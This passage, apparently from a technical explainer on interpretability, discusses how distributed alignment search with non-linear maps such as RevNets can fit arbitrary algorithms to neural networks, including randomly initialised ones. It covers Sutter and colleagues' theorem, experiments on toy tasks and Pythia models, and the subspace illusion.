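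The MLP, a flexible network trained on the same states, did not discover the code, and other learned maps, such as a RevNet, might have missed it too. Csordás and colleagues found it by examining the gates and writing down a formula, and they did not try a neural alignment map. They studied only GRUs on one artificial task. The code suits reading a sequence forwards or backwards, but not looking up arbitrary positions. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because language models must fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this.

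Two studies from 2026 obtained their maps without training on interventions, which makes later success with interventions more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curved surface to a model's activations and another to its output probabilities, and only then tested whether moving along the first produced movement along the second. They also worked in the opposite direction, optimising interventions so that the outputs followed the output surface, and found that the resulting states traced the curvature of the activation surface.

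*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used DISCOVER, a method that describes an encoding in terms of symbols and the roles they fill, such as their positions. DISCOVER trains this description only to approximate the network's states. When the description was used to replace single letters in the encodings of MLPs, GRUs and transformers that compress a sequence into one vector, accuracy was near-perfect. Unlike DAS, DISCOVER is not trained to make swaps succeed, so it has less opportunity to supply a variable that the network lacks. The experiment confirms that the networks use the symbols and roles, but it did not test whether a rotation would have isolated them.

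There is much less independent confirmation for neural maps trained through interventions. Sutter and colleagues' RevNets keep IIA near its maximum in the third layer of the hierarchical equality network, where a rotation's score drops. The layer may hold the two truth values in a curved form, but a RevNet can also produce a high IIA on a network with random weights. In Kim's experiments on one behaviour of two chat models, a learned invertible network succeeded where a linear map trained in the same way almost completely failed, and it worked best in the middle layers. However, Kim reports no test on an untrained network, and Arad and colleagues report none for the shared task's featurizers.

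## Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

The RevNet's high IIA in the third layer of the hierarchical equality network is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some bijection fits the algorithm to the network. They prove this by constructing such a map, which shows where the perfect score comes from.

### Swaps that use only real inputs

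The theorem covers input-restricted interventions, which set a latent variable only to values it takes when the network runs on some input. That run may itself include a swap in an earlier layer, provided that swap was also input-restricted. Every DAS swap is input-restricted because its value comes from a source input. For example, if false and true correspond to the latent values 0.2 and 0.7 on real inputs, DAS never sets the latent variable to 0.4.

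An algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of a network if some alignment map makes every intervention on the network that uses values produced by inputs match the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. This is weaker than requiring a match for every possible value, but it is the version people use in practice. The restriction also keeps the set of interventions small enough for the proof to work.

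### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the hidden state at layer ℓ on input x, and let $p_\ell(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the network gives output y when its remaining layers run from the vector h. Let T(x) be the correct answer. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them as a first, a second, a third and so on, even if the list never ends.
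2. No layer loses information about the input, so $h_\ell(x) \neq h_\ell(x')$ whenever $x \neq x'$. A function with this property is injective.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output $y^*$ there is a vector h with $p_\ell(y^* \mid h) > p_\ell(y \mid h)$ for all other y. No input has to produce this vector.
4. The network has enough neurons in a compatible order. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, a variable that depends on another sits in a later layer, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
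5. The network solves the task, so its top-ranked output on every input x is T(x).

Under these assumptions, there are bijections $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_L$, one for each hidden layer, such that

$$\arg\max_y\, p_N(y \mid x, I_\phi) = f_A(x, I)$$

for every input x and every input-restricted intervention I. Here $f_A(x, I)$ is the algorithm's output under the intervention, and $p_N(y \mid x, I_\phi)$ is the network's output distribution after the corresponding swap of latent variables. The IIA is therefore 1 on any set of base and source inputs.

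"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. For hierarchical equality, this includes a strange algorithm that stores whether x2 = x3, which is irrelevant to the task. Its final step gives the correct answer if the stored value is accurate and the opposite answer otherwise. The stored value is always accurate on ordinary inputs, so the algorithm never makes a mistake on them. No one would expect a network to work this way, but the theorem applies to this algorithm as much as to the one that computes both equalities.

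### A network with two inputs

A made-up network with two inputs illustrates the idea. It should output 0 for input 0 and 1 for input 1. At the layer we examine, the hidden state is (−1, 0) for input 0 and (1, 0) for input 1. The network outputs 1 if the first entry is positive and 0 otherwise, so it solves the task.

The candidate algorithms all copy the input x into a variable v and then compute the output from v and x. On ordinary inputs v equals x, so the four final steps in the table are all correct. They differ only after a swap:

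| Final step | Base 0, source 1 (x = 0, v = 1) | Base 1, source 0 (x = 1, v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output v | 1 | 0 |
| Output x and ignore v | 0 | 1 |
| Output v AND x | 0 | 0 |
| Output v OR x | 1 | 1 |

We now choose an alignment map with φ(−1, 0) = (1, 10) and φ(1, 0) = (2, 20). The first latent variable stands for v, and the second is unassigned. Swapping the first latent variable gives (2, 10) for base 0 and source 1, and (1, 20) for base 1 and source 0. Neither input produces either of these vectors, so we can choose which hidden states φ maps to them.

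To fit the algorithm that outputs v, we set φ⁻¹(2, 10) = (5, 1), where the network outputs 1, and φ⁻¹(1, 20) = (−5, 2), where it outputs 0. To fit v AND x, we set these two values to (−5, 1) and (−5, 2) instead. We can fit the other two algorithms the same way, so all four reach an IIA of 1 without changing the network.

The map must still be a bijection on the whole plane. To ensure this, we can swap each of the four hidden states with its latent vector (for example, φ(1, 10) = (−1, 0)) and leave every other point fixed.

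A linear map doesn't have this freedom. If we use one to swap in both directions between two states, the two results add up to the sum of the original states, which is (0, 0) here. The first entries of the results cannot both be positive, so no linear map fits v OR x. A linear map can fit v AND x only in the borderline case where both first entries are exactly zero.

### The construction for many layers

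Sutter and colleagues extend this idea to any number of inputs and layers by induction. They choose a map for each layer in turn, and show that three conditions still hold when they move to the next layer:

- The value of each variable that belongs to the layer follows from its own latent variable.
- Running the remaining layers from the layer's state gives the algorithm's output, whatever swaps have taken place up to and including this layer.
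- The unassigned latent variables determine the values of all variables that belong to earlier layers.

The induction starts at the input, where the map is the identity and no swap has happened yet. The condition on outputs restates the assumption that the network solves the task, and the other two conditions hold because the input contains all the information they require.

If a layer has no variables of the algorithm, its map is again the identity. The layer preserves information about earlier variables because it does not merge different states.

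In a layer with variables, only countably many hidden states can occur before any swap there, since each one comes from an input and a finite number of earlier swaps. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every state its own number in every latent coordinate. In the toy network, 1 and 10 each identify input 0, and 2 and 20 each identify input 1. A single coordinate therefore determines the complete state it came from, and so the value of any variable. One latent dimension per variable is enough, so a small intervention size does not by itself rule out the construction.

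The map also has to handle the mixed vectors that swaps create. After the earlier swap from the source (D, D, E, F) into the base (A, A, B, C), the algorithm that stores the identity of the first argument outputs true. The assigned latent variable identifies the source, so the stored object is D. The unassigned ones identify the base, so the other objects are A, B and C. These four objects determine the algorithm's answer, and the inverse map must send the mixed vector to a hidden state from which the network outputs true.

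Such a state always exists. By the third assumption, at least one vector leads to true by a clear margin. The network is continuous, so all vectors in some small ball around that vector also lead to true. The ball contains uncountably many points, and ordinary states and other mixed vectors occupy only countably many of them. The inverse map can therefore give each mixed vector an unused state with the right output. An exchange like the one in the toy network then extends the map to the rest of the space.

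In this construction, the alignment map compares D with A. The network only converts the state the map selects into the word "true", and would do the same if the algorithm had reached that answer through completely different steps.

### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

Text and images satisfy the first assumption because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and images of a given resolution. The objects in hierarchical equality are vectors of real numbers, which are not countable, although their floating-point representations on a computer are.

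But the proof also relies on real numbers having unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion prompts of three tokens. One 32-bit latent variable could not give each of those prompts its own value, but it could easily do so for the few million inputs in an experiment.

#### Transformers

Whether layers preserve all information about the input is less obvious, because many parts of a transformer merge different vectors. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights from a continuous distribution is nevertheless injective with probability one, at every layer. Suppose two different states enter an MLP block, which adds the MLP's output to its input. There are two cases:

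- If the activations in the MLP's last hidden layer are the same for both states, the block adds the same vector to each, and they remain different.
- If the activations differ at some neuron, the results can coincide only if one of that neuron's outgoing weights has exactly one particular value. The probability of this is zero.

A similar argument works for attention blocks. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

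This result concerns the states of all tokens together and holds only before training. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts also have different states at the last token, and that training preserves this. Their proof uses the fact that the distance between two prompts' last-token states is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by finding one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero.

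A step of gradient descent is also an analytic function of the weights, and with probability one it cannot map the possible weights to a set of zero volume. The proof requires analytic activation functions such as tanh or GELU, a finite context length, a finite number of training steps and step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models. Consistent with the proof, they found no collisions, using a distance threshold of 0.000001. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at every position in one layer.

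Collisions are still possible if someone engineers them, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but the rounded models tested had no collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound basis for interpretability, because if every hidden state identifies the whole prompt, a failed probe cannot be due to missing information. But injectivity creates a problem for DAS, because it also means a flexible enough map can compute any property of the prompt from a hidden state, whether or not the network ever computes that property.

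The induction needs slightly more than either proof provides. Later layers must also keep apart the states that the inverse map assigns to mixed vectors, and no prompt produces those states. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the components of a transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors, but language models are invertible on actual inputs.

The gap doesn't matter when all the algorithm's variables belong to one layer, because no later swap needs the preserved information. For algorithms that span several layers, choosing the states more carefully closes the gap if the network is analytic. The states that later layers would merge with one already in use have zero volume, so every small ball also contains states that would stay distinct.

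#### ReLU networks

The ReLU is not analytic, and it can map a whole region of inputs to the same output. In Sutter and colleagues' network for hierarchical equality, the first hidden state has 16 entries, and the second layer receives only the positive ones. If at least one entry is negative, we can move the 16-dimensional input a short distance in some direction without changing any positive entry. All inputs along that line produce the same state in the second layer, so the network is not injective on its full input space.

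Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs with ten random seeds and found no collisions. A random sample would almost never contain two inputs from the same short line, so this is weak evidence about the full space. But it is enough for the theorem to apply to the sampled inputs, which are the ones on which experimenters measure IIA.

#### Reachable outputs and compatible order

A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state, which can make some outputs unreachable. This is called the softmax bottleneck. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0.1, 0.1). The fifth vector is a weighted average of the other four, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and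 no hidden state can make it the highest.

Sutter and colleagues cite Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, who found that such tokens can exist in theory but rarely do in practice. The assumption also applies only to the task's outputs. Hierarchical equality has two outputs, and in the language-model task that Sutter and colleagues use, the model chooses between two names.

The assumption about order excludes algorithms that are too long for the network. A chain of 40 variables, each computed from the one before, does not fit in 32 layers. People usually use DAS to test algorithms with one or two variables, so the assumption hardly limits the theorem in practice.

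### What happens if the network fails the task

The construction needs the fifth assumption, that the network has learned the task, only when base and source are the same. The swap then returns an ordinary state, and the output is whatever the network gives without intervention. Every latent coordinate identifies the state it came from, so a mixture of two different states never equals the latent vector of an ordinary state. The inverse map can therefore send each mixture to a state with the correct output.

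Suppose the toy network's state for input 1 is (−2, 0) instead of (1, 0). The network then outputs 0 on both inputs, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. We can use the same latent vectors, (1, 10) and (2, 20), and again send (2, 10) to (5, 1) and (1, 20) to (−5, 2). Both swaps between different inputs then match the algorithm that outputs v. Swapping input 0 with itself gives the correct output, 0, but swapping input 1 with itself gives 0 instead of 1. The IIA on the four possible pairs is therefore 0.75.

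In general, if there are M inputs, the network's accuracy is a, and all M² pairs are equally likely, this construction reaches

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{M}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and a network that gets all of them wrong, the IIA is 0.999. If the test set contains only pairs of different inputs, the IIA is exactly 1.

The network still needs some hidden state that produces each output, even if no input leads to that state. A network that outputs 0 from every hidden state could not match an algorithm that sometimes outputs 1. A randomly initialised network usually meets this requirement when there are only two outputs. This helps explain why Sutter and colleagues found high IIAs in randomly initialised networks and in trained ones too small to learn the task.

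The construction shows another way for IIA to exceed the network's accuracy. If the base and source inputs have the same value for a variable, replacing it should change nothing in the algorithm. But the map can send the mixture to a state that gives the correct answer even when the network answers the base input incorrectly. An IIA well above the network's accuracy can therefore be a sign that the map is computing part of the task itself.

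### A map that exists but may be hard to learn

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent will find one or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. The constructed map is a lookup table with a separate entry for every state and every mixture. Making it requires a complete list of the inputs, the algorithm's answer after every swap, and knowledge of which hidden states lead to which output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

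The table also jumps from point to point, whereas a RevNet built from continuous functions is continuous. A continuous map can still match the table on a finite dataset, because in two or more dimensions, for any two finite lists of distinct points of the same length, some smooth invertible map sends one list to the other. In practice, the fit is limited by how complicated a function the RevNet can represent and how well training works.

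The theorem applies only to the sampled inputs. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first argument, a RevNet's IIA on held-out pairs stayed near 0.50. With 1,280,000 training pairs, its IIA did not exceed 0.55 even on the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training pairs, the IIA on those pairs was above 0.99.

We would expect these results if the RevNet can memorise a small table but not a large one. The 5,120 weights estimated earlier hold about 164,000 bits, at 32 bits each. Memorising the answers to 1,280,000 swaps takes roughly one bit per swap if no rule predicts them, which is nearly eight times as many bits as the weights hold.

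The hidden states also make a general rule hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues measured the distance from each of 10,000 random states to its nearest neighbours among all 1,280,000. In the third layer, the smallest distance was about 0.0003 between states that share both truth values and 0.015, about 45 times larger, between states that differ in at least one. The states still differ between individual objects, but only by tiny amounts that a map would have to magnify greatly.

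The theorem can't fully explain why a RevNet scores well on held-out pairs. A pure lookup table would be useless on new pairs, so the RevNet must have learned something more general. How far it generalises depends on the test. On a randomly initialised language model, Sutter and colleagues' maps failed when the test names did not occur in training.

### Several algorithms in one small network

An interpretation can be ambiguous even when the map cannot compute anything. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One of several algorithms for XOR checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and outputs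 true if either holds.

The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could test whether each subset of neurons plays the role of an intermediate variable. They tried two candidate algorithms, and each reached an IIA of 1 at several locations in the network.

They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. Many parts reproduced the output perfectly, and the same part could have several consistent interpretations.

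Sutter and colleagues show that every algorithm that solves the task fits when the map is unrestricted, because the map can perform computation that the network lacks. Méloux and colleagues instead align variables with groups of neurons, without learning a map. There are finitely many groups, so an algorithm can fail the test. When two algorithms pass, the network itself may contain quantities that match the variables of both. Restricting the map would therefore block Sutter and colleagues' construction, but it would not make the explanation unique.

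Some of this ambiguity may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, an algorithm that computes both equalities and one that computes only the left equality are incompatible explanations of the same network, although the second is just the first with one variable left out. A network may also compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, so the same variable really does occur in both layers.

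Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. Someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers needs stricter criteria, or several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

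## Experiments on trained and randomly initialised networks

In practice, people train a map on a sample of swaps and measure its IIA on new ones, instead of building the lookup table from the proof. Sutter and colleagues did this with increasingly powerful maps, on networks that solve their task and on networks that cannot, including some with random weights.

### Three maps on hierarchical equality

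Their main experiment repeats the hierarchical equality task with a network of three hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide. Each object, x1 to x4, is a vector of four random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. After training on about a million inputs, the network answers more than 99 per cent of new inputs correctly.

Sutter and colleagues froze this network and trained separate maps for each layer and algorithm. They compared the identity map, which only selects neurons, with an orthogonal matrix and the RevNet with ten coupling layers and a hidden size of 16. They trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on another 10,000. For both equalities, a third of the swaps replace the left truth value, a third the right one, and a third both. Each pair of objects matches in half of the inputs, so chance is again 0.50.

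The table describes the best of ten runs for each map:

| Algorithm | Identity map | Orthogonal matrix | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | usually the lowest of the three | falls sharply in layer 3 | near 1 in every layer |
| Left equality | usually the lowest of the three | falls sharply in layer 3 | near 1 in every layer |
| Identity of first argument | about 0.50 in every layer | about 0.50 in every layer | about 0.50 in every layer |

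The orthogonal matrix reproduces the pattern that Geiger and colleagues found. Someone using only this map would conclude that the truth values are easy to swap early in the network and that something happens to them before layer 3. With the RevNet, no layer stands out. Sutter and colleagues conclude that many findings about where a network stores a variable do not carry over to a more powerful map. The scores don't show whether layer 3 holds the truth values in a curved form or the RevNet computes them itself.

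### The algorithm that no map fitted

None of the maps fitted the algorithm that stores the identity of the first argument, although the theorem implies that some map does. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their RevNet is too small, because it could fit 1,000 training swaps but not 1,280,000.

The order of the computation may matter too. For the two equality algorithms, the map can compare x1 with x2 while it processes the source, so the swap only has to carry a truth value into the base. For the identity algorithm, x1 comes from the source and x2 from the base, so the comparison can only happen after the swap. The inverse map must then either make the comparison itself or produce a state from which the network's remaining layers can make it.

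In Sutter and colleagues' network, the layer 1 hidden state is h = Wx, before any ReLU, where x is the input with its 16 entries and W is a 16 × 16 matrix. If W is invertible, the map φ(h) = W⁻¹h recovers the input, and the first four latent variables are x1. Replacing the base's values for these variables with the source's and multiplying by W gives exactly the state the network would have if x1 came from the source and the other three objects from the base. The network should answer nearly all such inputs correctly, so the IIA would be close to 1.

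This map is linear, though in general not orthogonal. The identity algorithm therefore fits layer 1, but training failed to find the map, perhaps partly because of the matrix W. Sutter and colleagues found that the closest two inputs were about 0.085 apart, while the closest two states in layer 1 were only 0.0006 apart. W must therefore shrink some differences between inputs by a factor of about 150 or more, and a map that recovers x1 may have to magnify them by as much.

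The same calculation makes the high IIA for both equalities in layer 1 less informative. Swapping the eight latent variables for x1 and x2 together also produces the right output and doesn't require the layer to contain a truth value. The layer could not contain one, because matrix multiplication can compute the difference between two objects but not whether they are equal.

Sutter and colleagues also tested copies of the network from earlier stages of its training. In the first half of training, some maps did partly fit the identity algorithm, mostly in layer 3, but the fit weakened in the second half. So whether a trained map fits an algorithm depends on the network, the layer and the map's capacity. The experiments show that trained maps can fit several algorithms that a researcher might seriously propose. Only the theorem supports the claim that maps can also fit arbitrary algorithms,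 such as the one that stores whether x2 = x3.

### Larger maps and random weights

To test how much the size of the map matters, Sutter and colleagues trained RevNets with a single coupling layer on the trained network. In layer 1, the IIA for both equalities rose with the RevNet's hidden size and with the intervention size. The other layers and the left equality algorithm showed similar patterns. The theorem requires only one latent variable per variable in the algorithm, so a larger intervention size probably helps because the map is hard to learn.

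They then trained the network for two epochs, saving copies along the way, beginning with the random weights. They trained new maps on every copy, with eight latent variables for each truth value. On the network with random weights, the most powerful map reached an IIA above 0.80 for both equalities in layer 1, in the best of five runs. Simpler maps reached high values only gradually, as the network learned the task.

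A network with random weights has not learned to compare objects. Its first hidden state is the input multiplied by a random matrix, and the later layers mix the entries at random. The test swaps use new random objects, so the RevNet itself must have learned to recognise matching pairs.

This function is easy to learn. The difference x1 − x2 is zero for matching pairs and almost never close to zero for other pairs, and a few ReLUs can distinguish the two cases. The random layers only have to output true for some hidden states and false for others.

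As the previous section showed, a lookup table could bring the IIA close to 1 even on a network that fails the task. The RevNet did not reach that IIA, so its capacity or its training must have limited it.

In untrained networks, a fitting map was easier to find for later layers. One likely reason is that the network's final step is linear. In layer 3, a flat boundary separates the states that lead to true from those that lead to false, so the inverse map only has to put each state on the correct side. In layer 1, the inverse map has to find states that still give the right output after two more random layers.

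### Networks with a known algorithm

In most DAS experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. An appendix by Sutter and colleagues gets around this by training networks to use a particular one. The input has six objects, and the correct output is the truth value of

$$\big((x_1 = x_2) \land (x_3 = x_4)\big) \lor \big((x_3 = x_4) \land (x_5 = x_6)\big),$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". They call this the distributive law task, because that law of logic gives two ways to compute the answer:

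- And-Or-And stores whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third pairs both match. It outputs true if either stored value is true.
- And-Or stores whether the second pair matches, and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches. It outputs true if both stored values are true.

The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, but their outputs can differ after a variable is replaced with its source value. Suppose no pair matches in the base and the first two pairs match in the source. Replacing the first variable of And-Or-And makes the output true. Replacing either variable of And-Or alone leaves the output false, because the other variable keeps its base value, which is false.

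Sutter and colleagues first trained a network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons on the task alone, to perfect accuracy. They chose swaps that change the correct output half the time, so an intervention with no effect has an IIA of 0.50. With an orthogonal matrix, And-Or had a higher IIA than And-Or-And, whose IIA fell to around 0.50 in the later layers. With a RevNet of ten coupling layers and hidden size 24, both algorithms had an IIA near 1 almost everywhere. On networks with random weights, RevNets often reached an IIA above 0.80.

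The ranking of the algorithms reversed with weaker RevNets. With one coupling layer, a hidden size of 4 was enough for an almost perfect fit to And-Or-And, but no hidden size gave a perfect fit to And-Or in layer 2. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may start with a linear form of And-Or-And and later make it non-linear, and that it may not use And-Or at all. The orthogonal matrix's better fit to And-Or is evidence against this. The IIAs are not enough to determine which algorithm the network uses.

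They then trained networks to use one algorithm or the other. The method is the reverse of DAS. It keeps the map fixed, here as the identity, and adjusts the network's weights until swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts. In layer 2, twelve neurons stood for each of the algorithm's variables. A quarter of the training examples were ordinary inputs, and the rest contained swaps of one variable or both. Afterwards, Sutter and colleagues froze the networks and searched them for both algorithms. These are the approximate IIAs in layer 2:

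| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | identity or orthogonal | 1 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 1 | near 1 |
| And-Or | identity or orthogonal | 0.65 | 1 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1 | 1 |

The simple maps give the built-in algorithm a perfect score and the other algorithm a clearly lower one, while the RevNet gives both nearly the same high score. A researcher could not tell from the RevNet's results alone which algorithm each network was trained to use.

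In the network trained on And-Or-And, the RevNet's score for And-Or must come from information in layer 2 beyond the truth values of And-Or-And's two variables. Both variables are false in a base where only the first pair matches and in a base where only the second pair matches. If layer 2 contained only these two truth values, the two bases would have the same hidden state.

Suppose an intervention sets the And-Or variable for "the first or third pair matches" to true. The output should then be false for the first base, whose second pair does not match, and true for the second base, whose second pair does. No map can produce two different outputs from identical states, so the RevNet must rely on further traces of the objects that remain in layer 2, which the network does not need to compute And-Or-And.

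This experiment is a fair test of the RevNet but a rather easy one for the simple maps. The training procedure assigned each variable to its own group of neurons, the only arrangement that the identity map can find. The experiment doesn't show that an orthogonal matrix would identify the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables non-linearly.

### The indirect object identification task

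For language models, Sutter and colleagues used indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces two people, and then one gives or says something to the other. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The experiment compares only the first tokens of the two names, so there are two possible outputs.

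The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which stores whether the prompt has the pattern ABAB, in which the first-named person is the giver, or ABBA, in which the second-named person is. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. The example above follows ABBA.

Suppose it is the base, and in the source Omar and Lena find something and Omar gives it away, which is the pattern ABAB. Swapping the variable changes the pattern but keeps the base's names, so the algorithm now outputs Kristi, which is neither the base's original answer nor the source's answer, Lena. A successful swap must therefore transfer only the pattern from the source, not the names.

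The models come from Pythia, a family of language models published with copies saved during training. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and intervened in the middle layer. They assigned half of the hidden state's dimensions to the pattern variable and used RevNets with a hidden size of 64.

### Pythia before, during and after training

Only the two larger models learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues found RevNets that fit the algorithm to models of all four sizes. When the weights were random, IIA was 100 per cent at every size, although these models had not been trained on any text and could not have learned what a name or a giver is.

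The test prompts were new but used names that also occurred in training, and the fit to a random model disappears when the names are new. This is probably because the RevNet learns how the frozen layers respond to each name. To make a random model choose Kristi over Juana, the inverse map has to find a hidden state that the random layers happen to turn into a preference for Kristi. It can learn to do this for the names in its training data, but a random model gives it no basis for generalising to new names.

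The fit was worse on the 31-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models after full training than before it. If IIA measured how much of the algorithm a model contains, one would expect the opposite. Sutter and colleagues suggest an explanation based on other research, which found that small language models saturate late in training, meaning that their hidden states come to point in similar directions. This may make it harder for the RevNet to extract the information it needs.

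For the two smaller models, training the alignment maps converged only with 64-bit numbers and a learning rate ten times higher. The loss could also stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. With the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter model, it hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then fell sharply in the last quarter of the run, which lasted about 7,800 steps (two passes over a million swaps in batches of 256). Stopping at step 5,000 would have led to the conclusion that the algorithm does not fit.

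The Pythia experiments, including the search for good settings, took about 30 hours in total on one GPU. Most researchers therefore have more than enough compute to fit an algorithm to an untrained language model, and could do so unintentionally.

#### The training curves

The 410-million model begins to solve the task at around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on copies of the model from before and after that point:

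| Map | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 coupling layers | near 1 at every step, including random weights |
| RevNet, 4 coupling layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 coupling layers | reaches 1 later in training |
| Orthogonal matrix | roughly follows the model's own accuracy, close to 1 only at the end |

The dip at step 1,000 may occur because the model is then mostly predicting words by their overall frequency. If its output depends little on the context at that point, it also depends little on the hidden states, so the inverse map has fewer ways to change the answer. The eight-layer RevNet could still change it.

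The RevNets' advantage over the matrix on the early copies of the model must come from their non-linear form, because by the count used earlier, a RevNet with four coupling layers has almost as many weights as the matrix has free angles.

The curve for the orthogonal matrix rises when the model learns the task, as one would hope for from an interpretability method. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the trained model encodes the pattern linearly, but say that they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so this map too may be learning part of the task. The curve also comes from only one task and one algorithm, which correctly describes the task's structure.

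#### Other random seeds

Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds, to check that the results do not depend on one particular model. The main results held for three of the five. One of the others never learned the task, even after full training. The other learned it, but no map fit well, not even the most complex one.

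The second exception is useful because a perfect map exists for that model if the theorem's other assumptions hold. Sutter and colleagues attribute the exception to the training of the map and say they lacked the computing resources to search its settings extensively. A low IIA therefore does not prove that the model lacks the variable, whether the map is a RevNet or a rotation.

### Larger models and simpler maps

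The largest model in these experiments has 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, studies larger trained models, Pythia-1b with about one billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with eight billion. It uses linear maps, so it extends the concern about false fits but doesn't repeat the RevNet experiments at a larger scale.

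The map they use is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, which can stretch and skew them. The experimenters then swap the first coordinate. With this map, unlike a rotation, the direction that extracts the value can differ from the direction that inserts it.

For Pythia-1b, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The model does not follow this rule on ordinary inputs, but they trained a map whose swaps make the model prefer a singular or plural verb according to the gender of the source's subject. Rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

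Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for the carry in two-digit addition, the variable on which plain DAS scored poorly in the shared task. The model solves more than 99 per cent of the additions, but rotations fail to isolate the carry. A slightly more flexible map produces the predicted change in the tens digit. They argue that this map too has connected two unrelated directions and has not found a variable that the model uses to add. If they are right, a false fit can occur without a RevNet, a random network or any non-linear function.

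## Whether keeping the map linear avoids the problem

Restricting the alignment map to rotations blocks the construction in the theorem's proof. A rotation's k directions determine the hidden state that results from every pair of base and source states, so it cannot assign a separate hidden state to each mixture. Sutter and colleagues therefore exempt linear maps from their conclusion that causal abstraction becomes uninformative.

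Their experiments also support this. The orthogonal matrix's IIA rose as Pythia learned its task, and it was higher for the algorithm built into a network than for the alternative algorithm.

These results suggest that linear maps produce fewer false fits, but the theorem sets no limit on how many remain. Comparing maps to learn how networks encode variables is also circular, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because each map already assumes an answer.

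### Above-chance scores on random networks

Rotations had produced suspicious scores before anyone tried a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues note that causal abstraction methods sometimes score above chance on randomly initialised models, citing the original DAS paper by Geiger and colleagues and *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts.

When a task has two fixed answers, such as "he" and "she", a linear map can get many swaps right even in a language model with random weights. Such a model still turns different words into different vectors, so some direction in its hidden states will usually separate "man" from "woman". The model's last step scores each token by a dot product with that token's vector, so moving the final state along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" changes which of them scores higher. The linear map can produce the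 swaps by connecting these two directions.

Indirect object identification is harder to fit this way because the answers are names that change from prompt to prompt. An untrained model is unlikely to have a single direction that favours the first-named person, whoever that is. This may be why the orthogonal matrix did poorly on the early Pythia copies, in which case that result is weaker evidence about linear maps in general than it seems.

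### The subspace illusion

A similar combination of directions can occur in trained networks. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the base and source differ along it and the later layers respond to movement along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that these two properties can come from different directions:

- A disconnected direction varies between inputs, but the later layers ignore it.
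- A dormant direction affects the output when something moves the state along it, but ordinary inputs all have about the same value there.

Swapping along either one alone does nothing. The direction halfway between them has both properties, so a swap along it can work.

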